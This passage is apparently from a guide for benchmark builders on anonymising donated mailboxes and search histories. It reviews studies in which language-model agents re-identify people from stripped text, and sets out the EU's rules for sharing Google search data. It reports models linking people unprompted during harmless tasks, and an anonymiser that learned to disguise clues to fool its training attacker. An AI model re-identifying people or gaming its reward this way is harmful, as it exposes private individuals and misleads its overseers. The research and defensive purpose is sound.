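Masking names made almost no difference to the guesses on ordinary comments. Adversarial anonymisation prevented many of them, but increasingly lost the original meaning. A score of 0.42 is probably too low for a benchmark with fixed answers, and the most private version also introduced more invented content than the others. Some correct guesses will always remain, because a model that guesses someone's sex without any clue is right about half the time.

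GRASP is a small model that Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained to do all the steps itself. It runs on the builder's own computer, so the builder can protect private emails without sending them to an AI company. But one full round takes 13.8 seconds per text, so five rounds on 10,000 emails, one after another, would take about eight days.

When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded the model only for making the attacker's guesses wrong, it learned to disguise clues instead of deleting them. This worked against the attacker model used in training, but the stronger GLM-5 still correctly guessed 43.0% of the attributes in the harder texts, compared with 37.7% under the normal reward. Builders using this method could face the same problem, so they should test the final text with a different and stronger model than the one that guided the rewriting.

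Guessing someone's age is far from enough to identify them. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested whether language models with web search could use such clues to find a person's name. They took 53 interview transcripts in which such a model had already identified the speaker, applied different treatments, and had three models try again.

After masking with Presidio, the models still identified 26 to 40 of the 53 speakers, depending on the model. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) also found that masking left most speakers identifiable in a sample of invented interviews about real people. Rewriting the 53 speakers' transcripts once with a short instruction reduced the number identified to between 11 and 18. A longer instruction that also listed what to preserve did worse, leaving 23 to 33 identifiable. The adversarial method of 2025 left 10 to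 12. These transcripts were unusually risky to begin with, so the numbers do not apply to interviews in general, but they allow a fair comparison between the treatments.

Li, Wen and Li's own method, AURA, left between none and seven. A model first searches the web for further details that could identify the particular speaker, and adds them to the usual eight attributes. An adversarial loop then rewrites the transcript. AURA compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed, and writes several new versions of only those passages. It keeps the version that reveals least, breaking ties by the amount of information lost.

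The tailored list of details seems to account for most of the gain in privacy. With only the eight standard attributes, AURA left 3 to 14 speakers identifiable, similar to the 2025 method. Rewriting only the risky passages helped preserve content. Li, Wen and Li measured the share of links between speakers' backgrounds and their statements that a judge model could still recover. It was 95.6% after Presidio, 72.0% to 76.1% after AURA with a tailored list, and 66.3% after the 2025 method.

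Losing a quarter of these links may be acceptable to someone studying general attitudes in interviews, but it is a lot for a benchmark with questions about individual facts. A builder can reduce the damage by marking the passages that contain answers before rewriting starts. If a marked passage is also identifying, the builder has to drop the question or change its answer. Restricting changes to certain passages also makes hand review easier, since the reviewer can see each change next to the original wording.

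Li, Wen and Li also tested a method that replaces words at random under differential privacy. At its strictest setting (ε = 10 per word), the models identified nobody, but the judge could not recover any of the links. At the loosest setting, the judge recovered 59.3% of the links, and the models identified between 4 and 10 speakers. AURA preserved more and protected at least as well on most measures, though it has no mathematical guarantee. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh likewise warn against treating GRASP's output as a guarantee of anonymity.

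### The detail that remains

If the builder rewrites Nora's mailbox with the eight standard attributes, her name, her town and the operations on dogs are gone, and the email to Tom no longer mentions the bees. An outsider who knows her age band, region, broad occupation and choir still has 29 people who could be Nora.

But in a message from August, Nora offers a colleague a jar of honey from her own hives. The message contains no name or place, and beekeeping is not one of the eight attributes, so the rewriting model left it alone. If one person in 1,000 keeps bees, and health professionals who sing are no more or less likely to do so than anyone else, the expected number of matches falls to

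29 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.03.

Nora keeps bees, and there is only about a 3% chance that any of the other 28 women does too. Anyone who knows her as the beekeeper in the choir can be almost certain that the mailbox is hers. If a reviewer notices the message and changes the honey to "something from the garden", which might fit half of the women, about 14 candidates remain.

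## What remained identifiable in released search histories

Leftover details like Nora's honey have identified real people in search logs. In 2006, AOL published a log of about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users. AOL had used pseudonyms, so all of one person's searches carried the same code. Journalists at the *New York Times* read the searches under one code and found the woman who had typed them. Sánchez and colleagues note that searches about her own neighbourhood helped. Identifying her also linked her name to every other search under that code.

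### Giving AOL's histories to an AI agent

Twenty years later, Ko, Jeong and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their searches, as the journalists had (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026). They kept histories with more than 200 searches and some sign of where the person lived. They used a language model to discard histories in which people had searched for their own name or pasted in a CV. From the rest, they selected 40 in which the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests kept recurring.

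A Gemini agent with web access received only the search history and looked for public pages about someone who fitted it. The researchers counted a case only if the agent named a specific person and the researchers could corroborate the name by hand. They corroborated 10 identities.

Some of the ten had searched for web domains or licences that also appeared in business registers. Others combined a profession with a local institution and a distinctive way of life, much as Nora combines veterinary work with a choir. In a few histories, the title of a creative project or the name of a competition matched a public record.

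The average AOL user had only about 31 searches in the release, so Ko and colleagues started with people who had at least six times as many, then chose histories that were rich in clues. Their result of 10 out of 40 therefore doesn't mean that an agent can identify a quarter of AOL's users. The researchers report a count instead of a rate because nobody knows how many AOL users are identifiable at all. The count is also uncertain. AOL never published the real names, so a well-corroborated match could be wrong, and the agent may have been right about people whose web pages have since disappeared.

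The experiment shows that deleting people's searches for their own names is not enough to protect a long history. One alternative, used in the largest current release of search data, is to break up the histories and publish each search separately.

### Alphabet's method and the Commission's objections

Google handles about 90% of web searches in Europe. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to give rival search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web, data on what people search for and click on. Alphabet must first anonymise any personal data.

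Alphabet has offered such a dataset since March 2024. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, a trade-press account of the Commission's full decision, reports that Alphabet released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. It released figures about a search result only if at least five signed-in users had seen that result in the same country, on the same type of device, in the same quarter. This is k-anonymity with the query text treated as a quasi-identifier.

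The two thresholds removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries and 30% to 40% of all searches. The share of distinct queries removed is much higher because people rarely phrase a search in exactly the same way. Over 13 months, 80% to 90% of distinct queries were each made by only one user. Only one company licensed the data, and it bought a small sample.

The Commission paid the privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines to help design an alternative. Desfontaines writes in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* that rivals can already answer common queries, such as those about tomorrow's weather, but struggle with new and ambiguous ones. About 15% of Google's daily searches are new. Rare queries also lead to rarely visited pages that a smaller search engine may not have found yet. Alphabet's method therefore removed most of the data that rivals lacked.

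In May 2026, Alphabet proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar query that had passed the 30-user threshold. At least five users would also have to share each combination of query and metadata (the location, language and type of device). The Commission calculated that fewer than 10% of distinct queries would keep their original wording over 13 months, and that most would lose their language, device type and country. The replacements could also change a query's meaning. In one example from the decision, a search for a bus between two places lost the word "bus", although the software rated the two versions 97% similar.

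The Commission also disagreed with Alphabet about whom the Act protects. Alphabet tried to remove anyone's personal data from the queries, but the Commission reads the Act as protecting only the person who searches. If Nora looks up Tom's full name, the name may stay in the data as long as nobody can tell that Nora typed it. The shared dataset therefore still contains personal data about people like Tom, and the GDPR applies to it. Google emphasises on its page for applicants that the measures require it to provide personal data.

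DuckDuckGo reviewed its own search queries and found personal information in about 1% of them, according to Tech Policy Press' *A counterproposal to Google's approach to anonymizing search data*. Most of the names belonged to public figures. A similar rate for Google in Ireland would mean more than 250,000 searches containing personal information a day. As a rival search engine, DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in looser anonymization, just as Alphabet has one in stricter anonymization.

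### What Alphabet now has to do to each search

On 16 July 2026, the Commission set out its own measures. Suppose Nora types "beekeeping course near oldbridge animal hospital" into her phone.

Alphabet removes a user's account name, IP address and device number, along with the exact time of each search and the layout of the screen. It also removes the web addresses of advertisements and any results based on the user's account, such as directions home, and replaces photographs used as searches with a placeholder. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* calls what remains a "haystack" of loose queries. Ted considers separating the queries from one another the most important step. AOL skipped it, so journalists could read one woman's searches together.

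Alphabet next deletes any query containing an item that is not on its allow list. To update the list each month, it takes 13 months of searches by signed-in users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Software picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers, then splits the remaining text into single words. An identifier or word joins the list if at least 50 users have searched for it, and stays there for five years. The deletion is meant to remove secrets such as passport numbers and private links, but it also removes many harmless typing errors. All six words in Nora's query are common, so it passes.

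Alphabet then deletes queries longer than 95% of the distinct queries in the same language in 2025, because very long queries may be text that someone accidentally pasted from a private document. The limit for English is 58 characters, and Nora's query has 48.

Length is only a rough guide to risk, because many people may type the same long question while a short one can be unique. The limit will also delete more queries as people write longer ones, which AI search encourages. Sánchez and colleagues estimate that the limit removed about 8% of distinct English queries in Ireland between March and August 2026. Extending the trend from only those six months, they forecast that the share will rise to between 12.5% and 15.4% in 2028.

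The record of Nora's search still includes her language, type of device and region. The regions are European statistical areas with roughly 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants. At least 1,000 signed-in users with the same combination must have searched within the same 24 hours. If fewer did, Alphabet replaces the region with the country, and if that group is still too small, it deletes the record. According to the European Commission, 95% of users are in groups of at least 29,000.

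The record also includes the day of the search. Rivals receive each day's data at least a week after the searches.

Finally, Alphabet may connect a few searches by the same person. If Nora types "beekeeping course" and then adds more words, or clicks on a suggested correction, the searches receive a shared random code. A group can contain at most three searches, and no search can belong to two groups. Rivals can use these groups to learn how people refine a query. The last search in a group usually already contains what the earlier ones would reveal.

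Several of these limits are stricter than in the Commission's draft of April 2026, which required only 50 users per metadata group and did not cap the number of connected searches. After Google's engineers reported identifying several people under the draft, the Commission enlarged the regions and raised the minimum group size to 1,000 users. It did not change how Alphabet filters the query text. A query of common words can therefore still be unique, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary that welcomes most of the changes. Nora's query passes every step even if nobody else has ever typed it.

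| | Alphabet's method since 2024 | The Commission's measures |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be common | The whole query | Each name, number or word in it |
| Users who must have typed it | 30 worldwide | 50 in the European Economic Area |
| Distinct queries this removes | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Most precise location | Country | Region |
| Most precise date | Quarter | Day |

Besides these changes to the data, the Commission relies on rules for recipients. They must keep the dataset separate from their other data, delete it after 13 months and pass regular audits. Their contracts also forbid them to try to identify anyone.

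### How many records remained unique

Sánchez and colleagues at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Catalonia examined six months of real Google searches after Alphabet had applied the measures. Alphabet, which opposes the measures, supplied the data and computing resources and covered the expenses. The Catalan government, Spain's state research agency and the European Commission also supported the researchers, so both sides of the dispute contributed to the work.

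The Irish data contain 4.87 billion records from March to August 2026. The paper's text has "million" instead of "billion", which must be an error because its table lists 25.7 million records for a single day. Sánchez and colleagues counted the records whose query text occurred only once, then repeated the count for the text combined with region, language and device type, and again with the day added.

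| Period | Unique query text | Unique with region, language and device | Unique with the day as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 35.1% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| 1 week | 27.5% | 35.8% | 44.5% |
| 1 month | 22.6% | 29.9% | 43.9% |
| 3 months | 19.5% | 26.2% | 43.6% |
| 6 months | 17.9% | 24.3% | 43.8% |

The share of unique query texts falls over time because somebody else eventually types the same words. Including the day prevents this, since each record can then match only records from the same day. The share stays near 44%, or over two billion records in six months. The table suggests that about 36% of records would be unique if each gave only the week, and about 30% if each gave only the month. Coarser dates would reduce uniqueness, but most of it comes from the text.

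Sánchez and colleagues also criticise the Commission for leaving the day out of the combination that 1,000 users must share. This objection seems weaker because, as d'Entremont and colleagues describe the rule, Alphabet counts the 1,000 users within each day, so at least 1,000 people share the same metadata on the same day. However, the count does not include the query text, and adding it can shrink the group to one person.

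As with the census percentages, a unique record does not necessarily identify anyone. d'Entremont and colleagues point out that many attempts to link such a record to a name fail. The Commission argues that outsiders are unlikely to know the exact words someone typed, so it does not treat the text as a quasi-identifier.

The Commission's argument probably holds for most of the two billion unique records, but it doesn't hold for all of them, because an outsider can link a query to a person without knowing its exact wording. A colleague who knows that Nora has just taken up beekeeping could guess that a beekeeping search was hers. Some people also identify themselves in their queries.

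The percentages also leave out some exposed records. If Nora repeats her search later the same day, the two records match, so neither counts as unique even though both are hers. A builder who tests a dataset this way should count the people who share a value rather than the records.

### Why some identifying searches survived

Sánchez and colleagues also found names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses in the Irish and Spanish data. Many had survived because the filter checks each part of a query separately. When the detection software misses an email address or phone number because of unusual spacing, the filter treats the fragments as ordinary words. If at least 50 people have searched for each fragment, the whole identifier passes, even if only one person has ever typed it.

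Names can pass in the same way. Many surnames are also words for trades or places, and people often type them without capital letters. If the detector misses a full name, the allow list only checks whether the first name and the surname are each common. A full name can also be on the list because several people share it, yet still point to one of them when combined with a year of birth in the query and a region in the metadata.

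Some of these failures may come from Alphabet's implementation rather than the Commission's rules. According to PPC Land, the decision requires Alphabet to ignore spaces between digits when it splits a query. This should have kept a phone number in one piece, but Sánchez and colleagues found numbers that had passed as separate groups of digits. Better software could catch more such cases, but not every possible misspelling, and each added rule would also delete harmless queries, such as those containing product codes.

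An allow list has another weakness, which Sánchez and colleagues describe but did not test. Someone could use many fake accounts to search for a rare identifier until the list included it, then wait for the real person to search for it. The Commission doubts that this would be easy or reveal much. A threshold on the whole record would resist this attack better, because the attacker would have to guess the entire query in advance.

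#### Self-descriptions

The Commission argues that a name in a query usually belongs to someone other than the searcher, and that an attacker who assumed it was the searcher's would be wrong more than 99% of the time. This may be true on average, but people sometimes describe themselves in the first person in their queries.

First-person wording can make it much easier to identify queries about the searcher, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 queries containing a name are about the searcher, and that one in ten of these uses the first person, compared with one in 10,000 of the rest. An outsider who assumes that every query containing a name is about the searcher would be wrong 99% of the time. Among the first-person queries alone, 100 would be about the searcher and about ten would not, so the same assumption would be right 91% of the time.

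In the Spanish data, Sánchez and colleagues found 421,314 records with wording of this kind. A language model selected the 100 that seemed easiest to identify, and the researchers compared them with public sources by hand. They report identifying around a dozen people, some of whom had also disclosed something private. In a separate selection of 100 records focused on health, they identified more people, including some who had revealed a health problem. Spanish names made identification easier because most people have two surnames and the combination is often rare.

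Like Ko and colleagues' ten identities, these cases were deliberately selected to favour identification, so they do not show how many searchers are identifiable. The matches also rely on finding one person online with the right name in the right region, but another person with that name may live there and have no web page. In a separate intruder test on the same kind of data, Google's staff checked each suspected match for d'Entremont and colleagues, who warn that unverified matches can be misleading.

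#### Repeated starting points

People who ask for directions often start from home. In Ireland, a seven-character postcode identifies a single property, which leaves plenty of room in a 58-character query for the destination, which could be a clinic. This weakens another of the Commission's arguments, that a query short enough to pass rarely has room for both an identifier and something private.

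Detectors missed many of these postcodes, probably because they resemble product codes, and the two halves of each were common enough to pass. A starting point that appears in several searches links them as one of AOL's pseudonyms would, even though Alphabet has removed the account number. Sánchez and colleagues used business registers to name people at two such addresses, and could see from the searches where those people had apparently travelled over several months. These links are likely but not certain, because a repeated starting point is not always a home and several residents may search from it.

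#### Rare languages

A language that few people use in a country can also link searches to each other. In the Irish data for March, all of the roughly 50 unique queries in the rarest language were made on a single day. The queries repeatedly covered a handful of topics, and Sánchez and colleagues concluded that one traveller, or at most a small group, had probably typed them. The researchers built a detailed profile but did not identify anyone.

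The concentration of the queries on one day cannot by itself show that one person typed them, although their related topics make it plausible. If Alphabet applied the 1,000-user rule as the Commission specified, at least 1,000 signed-in users must have made searches that day that the software assigned to this language. This could happen if the software misjudged the language of a popular short query. On other days the group may have had fewer than 1,000 users, in which case Alphabet would have deleted everything in it. The case also shows that a large group gives speakers of a rare language little protection if the software put most of its members there by mistake.

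#### Reconnecting the searches

PPC Land reports that the Commission's experts tested how well software could link one person's searches back together. In a group of 1,000 searches, the chance of correctly linking searches on related topics was as low as 10%, and for unrelated topics it was close to guessing. The software linked very similar searches about 50% of the time in groups of 5,000. The experts' report had mistakenly given this figure as 20%.

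These results support breaking up the histories. Connecting two nearly identical searches reveals little, and an outsider has to connect unrelated ones to build a profile. But Alphabet objected that the experts had concentrated on English searches made on the same day. This is a serious limitation because such a test would miss a rare language or an address that recurs over several months.

A benchmark builder has to keep each history intact, because an assistant can answer questions about Nora only if her searches stay together. Anyone reading her donated history would see her searches about the beekeeping course, heart valves and the choir together, and would not need a repeated address or a rare language to tell that they came from the same person.

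## How language-model agents re-identify people from stripped text

To find Nora's name from her donated history, a stranger has to notice which details are unusual, think of public pages where they might appear next to a name, and rule out people who fit only some of them. This could take a skilled person hours for a single mailbox, and that effort used to protect people whom nobody had a special reason to look for. A language-model agent, meaning a model that can search the web and choose its own next step, can now do similar work in minutes for a few dollars or less.

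### From film ratings to ordinary prose

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, automated the matching for film ratings. Netflix, then a film rental service, had published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names for a data-mining contest. Their program scored every subscriber's record by how well it fitted a few ratings an outsider might know about, and gave more weight to films that few people had rated. In one form of the score, a film that c people have rated gets the weight 1/log c, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

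Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that two to eight movie ratings were enough to find a Netflix subscriber's record, or at least a small group of records that contained it. The dates could be off by two weeks, and some of the ratings could be wrong. They used reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the records of known users, and those records revealed the users' apparent political preferences.

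The attack worked because each subscriber had rated only a tiny fraction of the films, and almost no two subscribers had similar records. Narayanan and Shmatikov concluded that nobody can sort such data in advance into quasi-identifiers and other fields, because an outsider may know about any of the films.

But their program needed a table of films, ratings and dates, and could not use a sentence such as "I'm repairing a heart valve until late". *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model can turn loose prose into a list of facts about the writer and find candidates whose profiles have a similar meaning, even if the wording differs. The model can then compare the best candidates in detail and estimate how likely each match is. Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, and that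 language models mainly change the cost.

Ko and colleagues, whose agent also identified people from AOL's search logs, tested whether language models could repeat the Netflix attack without a purpose-built program. They drew 1,000 subscribers at random and repeated this three times. For each target, they took a few ratings, changed about half of them by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. The models received plain instructions to compare films, ratings and dates, and could run code but not search the web.

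| Ratings known | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

Ko and colleagues emphasise the result for two ratings, 79.2% against 56.0% for the older method. This comparison is slightly unfair to the older method, which was set to tolerate date errors of only 14 days when the test dates were off by up to 21. With a tolerance of 21 days, it reached 60.2%. GPT-5 was still well ahead, but Claude 4.5 did worse than the older method and varied widely between the three draws. With four or more ratings, all of them found nearly everyone. On tidy tables, the main advantage of a language model is that nobody has to design a matching method first. The test was also easier than the original attack, since each pool had 1,000 records instead of 500,000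 and always contained the right one.

### Redacted interviews with scientists

Interviews resemble email more than film ratings do, because the clues are in ordinary sentences. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI at work. Of these, 1,000 were with people from the general workforce, 125 with people in creative professions and 125 with scientists (Anthropic, 2025). An AI system conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and the participants consented to public release. Anthropic removed some identifying details, but the interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent research project from the initial idea to the final output, and such a description may fit only one published paper.

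Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to select the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned at least one published work. An agent then searched for the publications and rated its confidence in each match, giving seven interviews its highest rating. Li compared these with the publications by hand and accepted six. The project described in the seventh was probably still under review, though the agent had found earlier papers by many of the same authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

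The six matches are 25% of the 24, but only about 5% of the 125 scientists, because most of the scientists had not described anything the model recognised as published. Finding the paper doesn't always identify the speaker, since any of its authors could have given the interview. But some of the six matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has only one author.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed past research. It named 11 people, but the researchers rejected two because the transcripts contradicted those people's academic profiles, which left nine. Ko and colleagues accepted six matches among the same 125 scientists, but they cannot tell whether these are the six that Li found, since neither paper names anyone. All these counts depend on the researchers' judgement because the participants' real names aren't public.

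A correct match attaches a name to remarks the speaker might not want colleagues to read. Li found scientists who doubted their own technical skills or criticised their collaborators, and some who described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The reply describes the consent reasonably, but it doesn't show that participants understood the risk. As Li points out, the interviewer had assured the general workforce group that their answers would not be attributed to them personally.

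### Matching pseudonymous profiles

Researchers can measure an agent's accuracy only on people whose identity they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal web addresses. An agent with web access then named 226 of the 338 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly. It gave no name for nearly all the others.

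The agent did less well on Reddit. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics (52%), but only 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers in software (25%). Lermen and colleagues suggest that many of the career posts were too generic, with no employer or project to distinguish the writer. All these users had made their identities public somewhere, so they had probably been less careful than people who want to stay anonymous.

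Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At that price, one attempt on each of the 42 histories in JARVIS-Bench would cost at most $168, if a diary takes no more work than a forum profile.

In larger experiments, Lermen and colleagues replaced the open web with a fixed set of candidates. Recall is the share of people matched correctly, and precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct. An attacker can raise precision by proposing only the most certain matches, which lowers recall.

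| Profiles to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LinkedIn page with a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| An earlier and a later part of one Reddit history | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| One user's posts in general and specialised film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Lermen and colleagues summarise these results as up to 68% recall at 90% precision. The split Reddit histories come close, and the LinkedIn test reached 68.3% when the researchers cut the pool to 1,000 candidates. An adapted version of the Netflix method found almost nobody. But in the first two tests, that method worked only from lists of attributes, such as employers or the forums someone had posted in, while the language models could use everything the person had written.

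The film forums are the most useful comparison for an account history because they show how risk grows with overlap. At 90% precision, the attack matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The second group had only 241 users, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Larger pools make the attack harder, but not by much. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell roughly along the line

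recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase therefore costs about nine percentage points. The line gives 45% for a million candidates, though nobody tested a pool that large.

A bigger problem for an attacker is that many people may have no profile to match. Let π be the share of people who do. Suppose the attack correctly names a share T of them and gives a wrong name for a share M. It also gives a name, necessarily wrong, for a share F of the people who have no profile. Then

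precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

If T is 60% and both M and F are 5%, precision is 92% when everyone has a profile, 55% when one in ten people does, and 11% when one in a hundred does. An attack that works well on Hacker News users could therefore produce mostly wrong names for a dataset of private people, and each wrong name could harm someone who never took part.

The attacker can keep precision high by naming fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall would still be about 9% at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is weak because 90% precision would require the attack to wrongly name at most about one in a million people without a match, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such people.

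### Identification during harmless tasks

An agent may also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues built a test, InferLink, to measure how often this happens. Each case has two invented tables of ten people, one with names or customer numbers and one without. Exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five attributes, two of them rare. The researchers gave models harmless tasks, such as finding out whether customers who write many reviews also spend more. With the same tables, they also asked the models to find anyone who appeared in both, or one particular customer in the anonymous table. Each percentage below is based on 60 cases.

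| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Models vary widely in how readily they match people unprompted, as the gap between 13% and 77% for the harmless analysis shows. The tasks made matching likely, though, because each required the model to combine the two tables, and a shared rare value is easy to notice when each table has ten rows.

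An instruction to protect anonymity lowered the rates for harmless analysis to between 0% and 7%. It also lowered task-completion scores somewhat, from 0.97 to 0.92 for Claude 4.5 and from 0.87 to 0.77 for GPT-5.

This matters to a benchmark builder because the assistants under test will read the histories too. If an assistant can search the web, it might look up Nora's choir to check a rehearsal time and find her name on the page. InferLink did not test this, since its models had no web access and worked with tables instead of messages.

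### Interviews with known answers

There is no list of who gave the real interviews, so nobody can say how many speakers an agent missed. Wen and Li built AgentDoxx to solve this problem, starting with 822 people who had invited questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. A model collected facts from those pages and wrote an invented interview for each person, modelled on Anthropic's. The researchers then removed the remaining direct identifiers they found. Human judges who compared 50 of these interviews with 50 real ones guessed correctly 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

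Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings, most with web search, and removed the original Reddit forum from the search results. The best five combinations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the 822 people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a builder cannot count on AI companies' safeguards to stop such searches.

A response counted as correct if the right name was anywhere among its guesses. This makes the 48% look more useful to an attacker than it is, because most guesses were wrong. But the models' confidence ratings helped separate correct guesses from wrong ones. For six of the strongest combinations, 18% to 45% of all guesses were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the model marked as high confidence.

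The models' main difficulty was finding the right page. Once a person's name appeared in a search result, the models identified that person 91% of the time. Three open-weight models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, presumably because their training data included information about those people. This is a danger mainly to people with some public profile.

Occupation made a large difference. Counting only high-confidence guesses, the models identified on average 51% of professors and 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are all indexed and together often match only one person, while dozens of actors share the credits of a single film.

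### Why the rate was much lower in real interviews

Wen and Li also searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. The gap between this rate and the 48% on AgentDoxx comes largely from who the people were. Everyone in AgentDoxx had a public page, and their interviews contained facts taken from that page. The model that wrote the interviews was also instructed to include as many of those facts as it naturally could. The 48% therefore describes people who are already well documented online. Many of Anthropic's participants may have had no page that mentioned anything they said.

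The two searches also used different methods. For the real interviews, Wen and Li relied mostly on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. In a first pass, it gave a high-confidence answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of these it identified Anthropic's published dataset instead of a person, and in three it identified an organisation. They repeated the search and accepted a person only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs.

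The direct search produced a person's name for 72 of the interviews that went through these repeated runs, and 42 of those passed. A separate search produced one more match. High confidence was thus much less reliable than in AgentDoxx. The weaker model may explain part of this, but the precision formula predicts the same effect when few people can be found.

The 3.4% could be too high, because an agent can make the same mistake four times, or too low, because a stronger model might have found people this one missed. In their work on rewriting transcripts, Li, Wen and Li counted 53 identifiable interviews among the same 1,250, or 4.2%, but they also accepted cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Both figures are far below 48%. But a low average doesn't protect the 43 or so people concerned, and the builder doesn't know in advance who they are.

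### Masking, false details and privacy instructions

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of the AgentDoxx interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one of 12 combinations of model and settings had identified, so the identification rates start well above 48%. The table gives the average over the 12 combinations.

| Defence | Characters changed | People identified, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
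| Masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Telling the attacking model to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% |

An attacker can run several models, so the average understates the risk. After masking, 122 of the 143 people (85.3%) were still identified by at least one of the 12 combinations. Masking had so little effect because most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a time period. Masking also left many speakers identifiable in the 53 real transcripts.

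Replacing details with false ones protected people better. It stopped all 12 combinations on 44 of the 143 interviews, but at least one combination could still identify each of the other 99. Sometimes the replacement had missed a second mention of the same fact. Some models also treated a false detail that didn't fit as a transcription error and kept the right candidate.

A dataset builder would probably do worse than this, because Wen and Li knew which facts about each person were public, while a builder has to guess. False details, like invented names, can point to a real stranger, and the builder has to change the answer key to match them.

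A more practical approach is a model that marks the passages an attacker would use, whatever type of information they contain. Wen and Li trained a small open-weight model to do this on records of earlier attacks, including the searches that had led to a person. Removing the marked passages nearly halved the re-identification rate that remained after masking. So far, they have tested the model only on interviews of the same kind as those it was trained on.

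The privacy instruction has the lowest average in the table, but it can't protect a published dataset, because an attacker who runs the agent writes its instructions and would leave this one out. It is useful mainly to a company that controls the assistant.

Even there, it worked unevenly. The model still named somebody, rightly or wrongly, in 727 of 1,716 attempts (12 combinations across 143 interviews). It withheld a name in the other 989, but in 37% of those the person's real name had already appeared in its search results. In 58% of the 989, the response still described the person, often by occupation, institution and field, and a reader could put that description into a search engine.

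### Location histories and mailboxes

*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) tested agents on location data. Forty-three people in Switzerland gave the researchers their home and work addresses and agreed to the experiment. The researchers generated three weeks of phone positions around each person's addresses, added invented leisure stops and gave the agents only this data. The agents named 18 people correctly (42%) and one incorrectly. The researchers had judged 25 of the 43 identifiable after searching by hand, and the agents found 72% of those. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average.

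The 42% in the Swiss test is far above the roughly 5% that John Krumm identified from car journeys, but the two tests are hard to compare. Krumm used real GPS data, while the positions in the Swiss test clustered neatly around the true addresses. About half of the 43 Swiss test participants lived in single-household buildings, 19 were in a public residential register, and 33 appeared by name on a company's website. Thees and colleagues did not select people for their online presence, but they used a convenience sample, so the 42% is not an estimate for the Swiss population.

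The attack started from an exact home address, so a builder who replaces the coordinates of home and work with labels removes its starting point. A home in a large block of flats could also stop it. Thees and colleagues did not test coarser positions. Their simulated data left out people's real leisure visits, such as Nora's Thursday evenings at a rehearsal hall, which an agent might match with club membership lists or event programmes.

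None of these studies tested an agent on a mailbox. Apart from the AOL searches, the closest test was by Ko and colleagues, who used ChatGPT conversations from their own research group. From 1,916 sessions by at most 12 people, they selected 30 conversations with personal content and masked names, email addresses and file paths. An agent that read all 30 together named one person, and the researchers could confirm that it was right. It had combined a rough location, an affiliation, a research topic and the timing of events, none of which identified the person alone. One identification in such a small group is little evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that clues scattered across separate conversations can be enough to identify someone.

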